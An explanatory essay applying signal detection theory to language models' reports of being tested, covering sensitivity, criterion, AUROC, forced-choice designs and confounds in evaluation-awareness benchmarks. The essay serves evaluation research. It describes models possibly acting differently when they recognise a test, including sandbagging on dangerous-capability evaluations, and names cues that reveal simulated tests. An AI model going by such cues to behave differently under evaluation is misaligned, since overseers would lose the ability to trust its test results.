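# Do Language Models' Reports of Being Tested Show Discrimination or a Reporting Criterion?

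## Two explanations for the same report, and how signal detection theory separates them

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real work. Companies and government institutes evaluate language models before and after release. They give a model exam questions or tasks in a simulated company, with invented colleagues and files, and record what it does. In deployment, people or software systems send the model work because they want its output. Each interaction produces a transcript of the messages and any calls the model made to outside tools, such as a search engine.

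Researchers look for evaluation awareness in two kinds of written report. Prompted reports are a model's answers when researchers show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Unprompted reports are remarks such as "this looks like a test" that a model makes, without being asked, in its output or written reasoning. Much of the literature calls these unprompted reports verbalized evaluation awareness.

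The two measures can give different results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran two Anthropic models through simulated research jobs that offered chances to sabotage safety work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. When the researchers asked both models outright to tell the sabotage tests from deployment transcripts, Opus was slightly more accurate, by 2 to 3% in some settings. Opus mentioned testing about half as often as Sonnet but was no worse at recognizing tests, so the mentions alone would wrongly suggest that it was less aware.

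Developers rely heavily on test results to decide whether a model is safe to release, but those results carry over to deployment only if the model acts the same way in both. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a model's behaviour could differ if it recognises a test. It might behave well because it is being tested, behave badly because nothing in a simulation has consequences, or deliberately underperform when the test measures a dangerous capability. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

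It is less clear how much harm recognition does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar production use at OpenAI, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the evaluation measured had a large effect, whether or not the description was correct. So a model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying so, and acting on it. Counting reports measures the second, which may not match the first.

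Suppose a model remarks on testing in 69% of the tests it goes through. It may be good at telling tests from real use, or it may make the same remark just as often in real use. Similarly, a model that never mentions testing may be unable to spot tests, or it may need overwhelming evidence before it mentions one. Even an accurate measure of how often a model reports testing during tests cannot show which explanation is correct.

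Psychologists have long had this problem with people. A listener who reports a faint tone on nine trials out of ten may have keen hearing or a habit of saying yes. To separate the two, psychologists use signal detection theory, which began in work on radar. David Green and John Swets set it out for psychology in a 1966 textbook. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) describes the distinction between sensitivity and criterion setting as central to the theory. Sensitivity is the ability to distinguish two states of the world, and the criterion is the amount of evidence an observer needs before giving a particular answer.

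### One number, two distributions, a threshold

Signal detection theory simplifies drastically by treating everything an observer picks up from a case as a single number, called the evidence. The higher the number, the more the case looks like a test rather than real use. For a language model reading a transcript, the evidence might come from exam-like phrasing, invented-looking data, or a tool whose replies contradict each other. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stronger models pick up on the last two kinds of cue more easily.

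Some tests are crude and some are subtle, so their evidence values vary around an average. The standard version of the theory assumes that these values follow a bell curve, and that the values for deployment cases, which have a lower average, follow another of the same width. (Dropping the assumption of equal width changes some of the arithmetic, which matters for the experiments that shift the criterion.) The two curves overlap because some real requests look staged and some tests look real.

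The observer then compares this number with a threshold and reports a test only if the number exceeds it. There are four possible outcomes. When the case is a test, reporting a test is a hit and failing to report one is a miss. When the case is deployment, reporting a test is a false alarm and not reporting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate H is the share of tests that the observer calls tests, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of deployment cases that it calls tests. These two rates determine the others, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − FA.

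Signal detection theory can describe a language model's reports even if the model contains no literal threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, calls the mapping functional rather than literal, and uses the theory to separate performance into components without claiming anything about how a model computes its answers. Similarly, words such as "reluctant" and "ready" here describe where the threshold is, not a model's feelings or aims.

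Signal detection theory uses the function z to calculate the two quantities from the two rates. The function converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. The z of a proportion is the point with that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.50) = 0. About 69% lies to the left of a point half a standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.69) is about 0.5, and by symmetry z(0.31) is about −0.5. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

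If a model reports 69% of tests, then 69% of the tests' bell curve lies above its threshold, and the threshold must sit half a unit below the centre of that curve. In general it sits z(H) units below the centre of the tests' curve and z(FA) units below the centre of the deployment curve (a negative value means above). Subtract one from the other and the threshold drops out, leaving the distance between the two centres:

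d' = z(H) − z(FA)

This is the sensitivity, pronounced "d-prime". It is zero when the curves coincide and grows as they move apart. Average the two distances instead, flip the sign, and the result is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2

The criterion, c, is 0 when the threshold sits exactly halfway between the means of the two distributions. A positive c means the observer needs more evidence than that to say "test", and a negative c means it needs less. One can also calculate H and FA from d' and c, as *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) does for a memory experiment with people. If Φ is the inverse of z, the function that turns a distance back into a proportion, then H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c).

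### Three models

Suppose we measured three hypothetical models, each on a large number of tests and the same number of deployment cases.

| Model | H (tests reported) | FA (deployment cases reported) | z(H) | z(FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 31% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 16% | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| C | 69% | 69% | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A and C have the same hit rate, so a study that ran only tests and counted how often each model remarked on being in one would find no difference between them. But only A's reports carry information about whether it is being tested, because C answers "test" seven times in ten whether or not it is in one.

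From A to B, the hit rate falls from 69% to 50% and the false-alarm rate falls from 31% to 16%. A higher threshold alone would produce both drops, so they don't indicate a fall in awareness. The distance between the curves is the same in both models. B could produce A's answers by lowering its threshold half a unit, but C could not match A at any threshold.

The difference bears on what a developer should conclude. If a new version of a model moves from A's numbers to B's, the tests have not become any more convincing to it, and any worry about the model acting on its recognition stands where it stood. The move to worry about less is one from A towards C, where the false-alarm rate climbs to meet the hit rate, because there the answers have stopped distinguishing the two cases. (Even then the finding covers only the answers. A model may represent a difference internally that its answers do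 not use.)

Infobae gives real figures for both hit rates and false-alarm rates, from a comparison by Hsu and Arnesen. The six models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of real-use cases. The article does not match the ends of these ranges to particular models, but the possible pairings give bounds. The least favourable pairing, 57.0% with 23.5%, gives a d' of about 0.9, and the most favourable, 83.7% with 4.6%, gives about 2.7. The bounds for c are about −0.1 and +0.75. So on the equal-width model, the remarks of all six discriminate at least nearly as well as A's answers do, and their thresholds lie somewhere between neutral and fairly reluctant. The researchers call their matching of tests to real cases approximate, and part of the separation may come from differences in the tasks.

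A d' value describes a model's performance on a particular set of transcripts. The same model will have a large d' on clumsy tests and a small one on good imitations of real work. A c measured this way also depends on the transcripts, since its zero point is the midpoint between the two sets chosen. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* about benchmarks that ask whether a model should act. They add that the criterion absorbs every response bias, including a preference for the word "No". A c of +0.5 therefore shows that a model is conservative about reporting that it is being tested on these transcripts, but doesn't show why.

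### The ROC curve and the area under it

For a model with d' = 1, the equal-width formulas give these values for the two rates when only the threshold changes.

| c | H | FA |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 93% | 69% |
| −0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% |
| +0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| +1.0 | 31% | 7% |
| +2.0 | 7% | 0.6% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against FA for every possible threshold. It runs from the top right corner, where the model labels everything a test, to the bottom left, where it labels nothing a test. Models A and B lie on the same curve, while C lies on a different one, the straight diagonal where H equals FA. A larger d' bows the curve further towards the top left corner, where every test is caught with no false alarms.

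On such a plot, a model's sensitivity (d') determines which curve it is on, and its criterion (c) determines where it sits on that curve. Cacioli therefore predicts that changing what an observer gains or loses by its answers will move it along its curve without changing d', and that degrading the stimulus will lower d' without changing c.

A single number can summarise the whole curve: the area under it, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher evidence score than a randomly chosen deployment case. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Under the equal-width model the step from AUROC to d' is short. Draw one test and one deployment case and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is on average d', and because two independent sources of spread add up, its standard deviation is √2. The test wins whenever the difference is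 positive, which happens with probability Φ(d'/√2). Turned round, this gives

d' = √2 × z(AUROC)

so that a d' of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76 and a d' of 2 to about 0.92.

Computing an AUROC requires a graded score for each transcript, not just a yes or no. Li and colleagues asked the model up to five closed questions about each transcript and used the share of "evaluation" answers as the score. Across twelve models the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, which would be a d' of about 1.0 to 1.7 if the equal-width model held. Souly and colleagues followed the definition of AUROC almost exactly. They showed a model two transcripts at once, in random order, and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. When both transcripts came from ordinary coding tasks, one real and one re-enacted in the institute's simulated environment, the best model picked correctly 62% of the time,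 a d' of only about 0.4. On the sabotage scenarios, as noted, models did distinguish the tests, so the same models' sensitivity differed considerably with the material.

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the transcripts. If the wording of a question raises a model's tendency to answer "evaluation" equally for every transcript, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUROC, which is why Li and colleagues chose the measure. The numbers of test and deployment transcripts don't affect it either. But as Cacioli points out, AUROC discards the model's position on the curve. Models A and B would both score 0.76, and that score doesn't show how often either will actually mention a test.

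### Why accuracy will not do

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, counts both kinds of error, but it mixes the two quantities in proportions that depend on the share of tests in the set. Here is the accuracy of the three models on sets with different shares of tests.

| Share of tests in the set | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 81% | 35% |
| 50% | 69% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 69% | 53% | 65% |

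On the first set, B looks much better than A, though the two have the same sensitivity. On the last set, C beats B by twelve points even though it cannot tell the cases apart, because it often answers "test" and most of the cases are tests. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) warns of the same problem for a model that judges whether buildings damaged by earthquakes or other causes need a red tag. If a benchmark contains many red-tag cases, a lower threshold for assigning red tags can raise accuracy while discrimination stays the same or gets worse.

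A common fix is balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, which removes the effect of the mix but not that of the threshold. In the ROC table above, where d' = 1 throughout, balanced accuracy is 69% at c = 0, 62% at c = +1 and 53% at c = +2. An extreme enough threshold can therefore, by itself, bring a model's score close to chance. Balanced accuracy is also the same at c = −1 as at c = +1, so it cannot show whether a model errs by reporting tests too often or too rarely.

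Dong and colleagues found a real pair of this kind. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models call an outside tool when they should, gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models were about equally good at separating examples that needed the tool from those that didn't. To improve, Gemma would have to call the tool more often and Phi less often, but their balanced accuracies alone don't show this.

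### Below chance

If a hypothetical model D reports being tested in 31% of tests and 69% of deployment cases, its d' is −0.5 − 0.5, or −1. A biased threshold cannot produce this result, because moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. As long as the tests' curve lies to the right of the deployment curve, more of it lies above any threshold, so H exceeds FA. FA can exceed H only if the curves are reversed, with deployment cases yielding more "test" evidence than tests do.

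Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, makes the argument about a different judgement, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A bias towards answering "human" applies to all texts alike, so it cannot make the evidence for "AI" stronger on human texts than on AI texts. In his pilot work, the confidence ratings of one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, ordered German chat messages with an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34, depending on the prompt, where chance is 0.5. Reversing the ratings would give an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.80. Something in the model therefore responds to the difference between the two kinds of text, but the ratings rank them the wrong way round.

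Accuracy below 50% does not by itself show inversion, because an unbalanced set can cause it. C, for example, scores 35% in the table above without being inverted. Also, if one bell curve is much wider than the other, the ROC curve can dip slightly below the diagonal near one of its corners. A false-alarm rate slightly above the hit rate is therefore weaker evidence of inversion at a very extreme threshold than near the middle of the curve. An AUROC well below 0.5 is stronger evidence because it describes the whole ranking.

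### Where a good observer would put its threshold

How much evidence an observer should require before reporting a test depends on how common tests are and how bad each kind of mistake is. The best threshold is therefore not always c = 0, and a positive c is not necessarily a sign of reticence.

Suppose the observer wants to be right as often as possible. At any given evidence value it should say "test" if, among all the cases that yield that value, more are tests than not. Two things decide this. One is how much more typical the value is of tests than of deployment, which is the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at that point. If one measures the evidence x from the midpoint, the ratio works out to e raised to the power d' × x: it is 1 at the midpoint and climbs steeply to the right. The other is how many tests there are to begin with. If p is the share of tests, each test competes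 with (1 − p)/p deployment cases. The two considerations balance where e^(d' × x) equals (1 − p)/p, and that point is the best threshold:

best c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half of all cases are tests, (1 − p)/p is 1, its logarithm is zero and the best threshold is the midpoint. When tests are rarer, it moves to the right. Model B's c of +0.5 would be exactly right for an observer of its sensitivity in a world where about 38% of cases are tests.

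Suppose a better observer has d' = 2 and tests make up 1% of cases. Then (1 − p)/p is 99, and its logarithm is about 4.6. Dividing by d' puts the threshold at c = 2.3. With that threshold, the observer reports only about 10% of tests, and its false-alarm rate is about 0.05%.

Among 10,000 cases, 100 are tests and 9,900 are deployment. With the threshold at the midpoint, the observer would catch 84 tests and raise some 1,570 false alarms, nearly nineteen for every hit. With the threshold at 2.3, it catches about 10 tests and raises about 5 false alarms. It then makes 95 mistakes in all, compared with close to 1,600 at the midpoint and 100 for an observer that never reported a test. When tests are this rare and accuracy is the only aim, almost never reporting one is close to the best that even a sharp observer can do.

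An observer with d' = 2 discriminates well, with an AUROC of 0.92, higher than that of any of the twelve models in Li and colleagues' main comparison. At d' = 1, the best threshold for the same 1% base rate is 4.6, and the observer would report about two of every 100,000 tests. Even at d' = 3, it would miss just over half of them.

The relative harm of the two errors enters the formula in the same place as the share of tests. If a false alarm is k times as bad as a miss, and right answers earn no reward, the formula multiplies (1 − p)/p by k before taking the logarithm. If half of all cases are tests, d' = 2 and a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the best c is about 1.15, and the observer reports 44% of tests. If tests are 1% of cases but a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the best threshold is at the midpoint. Animals shift their criterion in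 the direction the theory predicts. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* describes how unequal rewards moved monkeys' criterion in a perceptual task so that they chose the side with the larger reward more often.

Language models may not place their thresholds near the best one. Laubrock told models what share of the texts were AI-written and compared their answers with those of an ideal observer. Base models shifted their thresholds too little in response to the stated share, while most of the versions further trained as assistants shifted theirs too much. The formula is therefore a standard for comparison, and a model's c shouldn't be used to infer how often it believes tests occur.

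A low rate of reports is compatible with either good discrimination or none. An observer with d' = 2 and c = 2.3 would report about 100 of 1,000 tests, and so would a model that has no discrimination and says "test" at random one time in ten. They differ only on deployment cases, where the random model raises a false alarm on 10% and the good observer on one in 2,000. A small deployment sample is enough to reveal the random model's false alarms but not to measure the good observer's rate. In 200 deployment cases, the good observer would most likely raise no false alarms, and because z of zero is minus infinity, d' would have no finite value without a correction.

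The same arithmetic can explain why models might almost never mention being tested unprompted but identify tests well when asked. A direct question about whether a transcript is a test may well suggest that tests are not so rare here, and it removes any downside to raising the subject. If that moved the threshold of the observer with d' = 2 from 2.3 above the midpoint to the midpoint itself, its hit rate would rise from 10% to 84% with no change in its ability to tell tests from other transcripts.

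Laubrock's pilot, also on authorship, gives an example of a model that discriminates well but rarely answers "AI". With every prompt he tried, each of four commercial models called at most 16% of the AI-written messages AI. But the confidence ratings from the largest model, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked the same messages with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, showing discrimination that its answers alone did not reveal. The ratings serve here as a finer-grained answer to the question about the text. Whether a model's confidence tracks its own mistakes is a Type 2 question, which needs separate measures. Claude Opus 4.6 had written some of the messages itself, and it called at most 14% of those AI.

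## Asking a model whether a transcript is a test

Researchers need a model's answers about both tests and real use to work out its sensitivity and criterion. The simplest way to get them is to collect transcripts of each kind, show them to the model one at a time and ask which kind each one is. Researchers usually call this model the judge. It reads each transcript afterward, so the method measures what a model can detect when asked, which may differ from what it detects while working.

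### From transcript to score

Li and colleagues built EvalDetectBench for this purpose. It contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. The evaluation transcripts come from 29 existing benchmarks, which include software engineering tasks, exam questions and attempts to extract harmful advice. For benchmarks that involve tools, the researchers did a new run with each judge so that it would read its own work. The deployment transcripts come from public sources and are mostly coding sessions and chats that users had posted or shared.

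Some of the deployment labels are debatable. Twenty of the deployment transcripts come from a set of red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Another twenty come from a mixture that includes Real Toxicity Prompts, a benchmark that also appears on the evaluation side. Calling any of these transcripts a test counts as a false alarm, even though it is a reasonable answer.

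A closed question follows each transcript, and the judge returns one of two labels, "evaluation" or "deployment". The benchmark has 20 candidate questions. Seventeen are direct, such as "Do you think the interaction is from an evaluation of the language model?" The other three don't mention evaluation, including one about whether anyone would suffer in the real world if the model's answer were subtly wrong. A transcript's score is its share of "evaluation" labels. The researchers call this score P(eval), although the judge never estimates a probability.

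The format follows a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues. Li and colleagues report that the benchmark had 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and that the nine models tested reached AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to complete a job. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for one model, GPT-4.1, and asked all the others the same five. Li and colleagues kept four and dropped the fifth because it relied on the assumption that only humans send models real work.

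They also chose a separate set of questions for each judge. They tried every combination of up to five of the 20 questions (21,699 in all) on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the one with the highest AUROC. This did not improve AUROC over the fixed five questions from 2025 for three of the six judges they compared, and it improved AUROC by up to 0.08 for the other three.

The AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 mentioned earlier come from this procedure. Within each company, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but the first was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the last was Claude Opus 4.6, a large one, so the increase could reflect size as well as release date. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

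The researchers chose the questions that gave the highest AUROC, so these figures measure elicited ability, meaning how well a model separates the transcripts under the questions that suit it best. That is the right measure if the worry is what a model could do. The figures are a poor guide to how the model would answer a user's own question, and they don't show whether it would raise the subject unprompted. They are also probably slightly too high, because they cover the full set of transcripts, including the fifth used to choose the questions.

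The choice of question can greatly change a model's answers. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 transcripts from SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from software projects, and GDPval, which uses tasks modelled on professional work. Asked whether the motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model, GPT-5.4 answered "measure" for at most 5% of the transcripts. Asked whether the interaction came from a benchmark or from production, it answered "benchmark" for more than 89% of the same transcripts. Both answers are defensible, since the bugs in SWE-bench were ones that someone once needed fixed. A study that used only one of these questions would have reported a hit rate near zero or near one, depending on the question.

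### Priming, and what AUROC does about it

Mentioning evaluation in the question may make the judge more likely to answer "evaluation", an effect Li and colleagues call priming. They report AUROC because priming that affects every transcript equally doesn't change the ranking. They acknowledge that this reasoning fails if the effect is uneven, for instance if it is stronger for ambiguous deployment transcripts than for obvious tests.

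A made-up example illustrates the size of the problem. Suppose the evidence that a transcript is a test centres on 2 for tests, 0 for the half of deployment transcripts that are plainly real, and 1 for the other half, which are ambiguous, with a standard deviation of one unit in each group. The AUROC is then the average of Φ(2/√2) and Φ(1/√2), or 0.84. Now suppose the question adds half a unit of evidence to some of the transcripts.

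| Transcripts that the question pushes towards "test" | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| All | 0.84 |
| Ambiguous deployment only | 0.78 |
| Tests only | 0.91 |

So uneven priming can move the AUROC in either direction. Li and colleagues treat prompted classification as an upper bound on evaluation awareness, reasoning that a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This is a plausible rule of thumb if the model answers honestly, which they did not test. But in the third row the question makes the judge look worse than it is, so the bound isn't strict. Measuring the unevenness would require a condition without priming, which, as the researchers point out, a method that works by asking can't supply.

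Even a perfectly uniform push can change the AUROC. Five yes/no votes allow only six scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so many pairs of transcripts tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win. With a single question, there are only two scores, and the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold. For a judge with d' = 1, a uniform push that moves c from 0 to −1 would lower a one-question AUROC from 0.69 to 0.62, because more tests and more deployment transcripts would share the top score.

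Asking five questions reduces this effect but does not remove it. In one comparison, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged at least 0.90 on each of its questions for every benchmark, so its scores for tests had almost no room to rise. Coarse scores also tend to make the AUROC underestimate the area under the smooth curve. The d' values of about 1.0 to 1.7 calculated earlier from these AUROCs are therefore approximate, even if the two bell curves have equal widths.

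### Who wrote the deployment transcripts

A false-alarm rate depends on which deployment transcripts the judge reads, and Li and colleagues found that it matters which model wrote them. They had six judges each score coding sessions by six models, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing. Because every session came from real use, the average P(eval) of about 0.5 means that roughly half of all the answers were false alarms.

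The researchers then split the variance of these scores by source. The identity of the model that wrote the transcript, which they call the generator, accounted for 11.25%. It should have accounted for none, since all the transcripts were equally real. Every judge, including those from other companies, rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment. Judges did not seem to favour their own family much. The average score was 0.498 for transcripts from the judge's own family and 0.521 for the rest.

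The identity of the judge accounted for another 27.08%. Some judges are much more likely than others to call the same real sessions tests. Because the experiment used only deployment transcripts, we can't tell how much of that difference is criterion and how much is sensitivity, but it is a reason not to compare raw P(eval) values between models.

The generator effect is a confound because, in a typical benchmark, the judge wrote the evaluation transcripts and a mixture of other models wrote the deployment transcripts. The two sets therefore differ in writing style as well as in whether they are tests. A judge whose style resembles real use will find its own tests harder to spot, and using deployment transcripts by GPT models instead of Claude models could change the judge's AUROC with no change in the judge.

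Researchers at OpenAI proposed resampling as a remedy. They remove the last response from a real conversation and have the model under study write a new one. Li and colleagues tried replacing the last one, three, five and nine messages this way. The generator's share of the variance stayed between 8.4% and 11.3% and did not steadily decline as they replaced more messages.

To find out whether the users' tasks or the models' style was responsible, they cut each conversation down to the first user message, followed by either the original model's first response or one written by the judge. Replacing the response cut the generator's share from 2.8% to 1.0%. It also reversed the order, so that the conversations taken from Claude went from looking the most like deployment to looking the most like tests. Style was therefore the main cause, and in Claude's case it outweighed an opposite effect of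 the tasks.

The researchers prefer to use deployment transcripts from the judge's own model family. Where there are too few, they propose a statistical correction. They group the deployment transcripts by the family that produced them and by whether they are chats or agentic sessions, rescale each group's scores to match the mean and spread of the scores for the judge's own family, and mix 10% of the rescaled score with 90% of the original. They leave the evaluation scores unchanged. For the six judges with suitable data, the correction raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, close to the values from own-family transcripts alone.

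This gain is less impressive than it looks because, on the procedure as described, almost all of it must come from breaking ties. Evaluation scores come in steps of at least 0.2, and a 10% adjustment is too small to move a deployment score from one step to the next, except in very rare cases. So it can change the order of an evaluation transcript and a deployment transcript only if the two were tied. For example, if a judge gives both transcripts five "evaluation" votes out of five, the pair counts as half a win. If the correction then lowers the deployment score to 0.98, the pair becomes a full win, although the judge answered identically about both. Each tie broken this way adds half a win, so a gain of 0.07 requires this to have happened in a net 14% of all pairs.

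Li and colleagues call the correction pragmatic, and warn that some groups are small and that own-family transcripts are an imperfect reference. Their evidence that it improves the ranking of models is also weak. The rank correlation with the own-family ordering rose from 0.83 to 0.89, which is the smallest possible increase from 0.83 with six models and no ties. The AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 are uncorrected, and the correction moves them so far that differences of a few hundredths between models shouldn't be given much weight.

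### Choosing between two transcripts

All of these scores start from a yes/no answer, so each depends to some extent on how readily the judge says "test". Researchers can avoid this by showing the judge two transcripts, one of which is a test, and asking which one it is. Psychologists call this two-alternative forced choice. The judge must pick exactly one, even if it would have called both transcripts tests or neither, so its yes/no criterion no longer affects the score. The share of correct choices directly estimates the AUROC.

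A judge comparing two transcripts may instead favour whichever comes first. If this preference is worth b units of evidence, the judge is right with probability Φ((d' + b)/√2) when the test comes first and Φ((d' − b)/√2) when it comes second. With d' = 1 and no preference, the judge is right 76% of the time in both orders. With b = 2, it is right 98% of the time in one order and 24% in the other, an average of 61%. Converting that average to d' gives 0.4, less than half the true value.

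Randomising the order stops a position preference from favouring either kind of transcript, but the loss of accuracy remains. To undo it, one has to score the two orders separately:

d' = (z(correct when the test is first) + z(correct when the test is second))/√2

In the example this gives (2.12 − 0.71)/√2, which is 1 again.

### Matched tasks at the UK AI Security Institute

Souly and colleagues used both yes/no questions and forced choice. In most comparisons of this kind, tests and real use involve different tasks, so a judge may separate them by the task alone. To deal with this problem, the researchers assembled three sets of transcripts. The first consisted of real sessions in which staff at the institute had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. For the second, a language model summarised the tasks in those sessions, and the researchers ran the tasks again in a simulation where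 another model played the user and made up the tools' output. The third consisted of the sabotage scenarios, run in the same simulation.

The first two sets share their tasks and differ in their environment. In forced choice between them, with the order randomised, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 was the best judge, with the 62% accuracy (a d' of about 0.4) mentioned earlier. Most of the judges did worse than chance. A position preference can't explain that, since it only moves accuracy towards 50%. Chance variation might explain it, and so might the identity of the writer, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all of the real sessions, while the simulated sessions each judge saw contained that judge's own work. Opus was therefore also choosing between Sonnet's work and its own. All the transcripts came from Claude models, which may limit this effect but doesn't rule it out.

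Forced choice can also compare two kinds of test. The institute built its simulation on Petri, an open-source auditing tool. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two, it picked the Petri transcript as more test-like 74% of the time. That corresponds to a separation of about 0.9, which shows that the institute's changes made the transcripts look clearly less test-like to Sonnet 4.5.

After each transcript, the researchers asked the judge a yes/no question: had it just been in an evaluation? The judges said yes at similar rates for the real and simulated coding sessions, and at high rates for the sabotage scenarios. These results are easy to misread because the rate for the simulated sessions is only a hit rate, and models A and C above had the same hit rate. The researchers' conclusion that the judges could hardly tell the simulation from real work also requires the rate for real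 sessions.

The high rate for sabotage scenarios also needs a comparison, and the institute's real sessions are only partly suitable. The judges did distinguish the scenarios from these sessions, often explaining that the situation was high-stakes and sensitive, but the real sessions were ordinary coding work. The study had no real sessions with equally high stakes, so it can't show whether the judges were recognising tests or only unusual tasks. Souly and colleagues say that models are probably not yet used for most tasks of this kind, so such sessions would be hard to collect.

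### When both transcripts are real

Forced choice removes the effect of a judge's general tendency to say "test", but the judge may also be biased against particular kinds of content. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested for this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts that both came from real use. It consistently picked chats containing harmful requests as less realistic and preferred ordinary coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. If the deployment transcripts in a comparison are harmless coding sessions and the test transcripts contain harmful requests, a judge with Sonnet's bias will score well without detecting anything artificial.

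The same researchers favour forced choice over ratings. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), it sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values. Their forced-choice measure, the realism win rate, is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the test for the real transcript. For a set of simulated debugging jobs, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave the simulator real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The same judge's sensitivity (d') fell from about 2.4 to about 0.6.

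In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) found that a realistic test should be expected to win about as many of its pairs as a real session does, which may be less than half. They took real coding sessions, cut them off partway and let a model playing the user continue them for up to three exchanges. A judge then compared the results with 30 other real sessions for realism. The continued sessions won 42% of their pairs, close to the 43% won by the original sessions, in which nothing was simulated. Simulations built from scratch won 29%.

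Measured against 50%, the simulations built from scratch have a d' of about 0.8. But by the same calculation the real sessions have a d' of about 0.25, so nearly a third of the apparent separation also appears when there is no test to detect. The close match between continued and original sessions is not very surprising, because a continued transcript includes the real session up to the cut. The comparison also uses only ten sessions. Still, the 43% figure is evidence against assuming that real transcripts always look real to a judge.

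Newer models may find matched tasks much easier than the institute's judges did. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, re-created 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's first message and showed each judge every pair in both orders. They tried to make the simulation more lifelike in two ways, by running the model inside the real coding software and by having a copy of the judge criticise the simulator's messages so that the simulator could revise them. Even with the better method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged more than 80% of pairs correctly, a d' of at least 1.2. The sessions, simulator and prompts all differed from the institute's, so the gap between 62% and 80% can't be attributed entirely to better judges. Still, the earlier near-chance result may not hold for current models.

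Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that some choices were intransitive. A judge might find transcript A more realistic than B, and B more realistic than C, but C more realistic than A. If each transcript had its own evidence value plus some noise, this could happen by chance but not as a stable pattern. A judge can produce it systematically if it compares different features in different pairs, perhaps the tool output in one and the user's tone in another. Then no single number per transcript can describe its choices, and a d' calculated from one set of pairs may not predict how well it will do on another.

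## Whether models detect tests or features that go with tests

In an experiment on hearing, a psychologist plays the same background noise on every trial and adds a faint tone to half of them. Only the tone differs, so a high d' means the listener can hear it. Tests and real use of a language model, however, differ in many ways. If the tests are multiple-choice questions and the deployment cases are chats, a model can get a high d' just by telling multiple-choice questions from chats. d' measures sensitivity to whatever differs between the two sets of transcripts, which depends on how the researcher chose them.

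Even in a varied benchmark, some features go with tests. In EvalDetectBench, 315 of the 413 evaluation transcripts are chats and the rest are agentic sessions, while only 188 of the 333 deployment transcripts are chats. A judge that labeled all chats, and only chats, as tests would have a hit rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 56%, which gives a d' of about 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.60. The judges that Li and colleagues tested scored 0.76 to 0.89, so they used more than the difference in format. But some of what they used may have been other features that go with tests, such as the style of the model that wrote the transcript.

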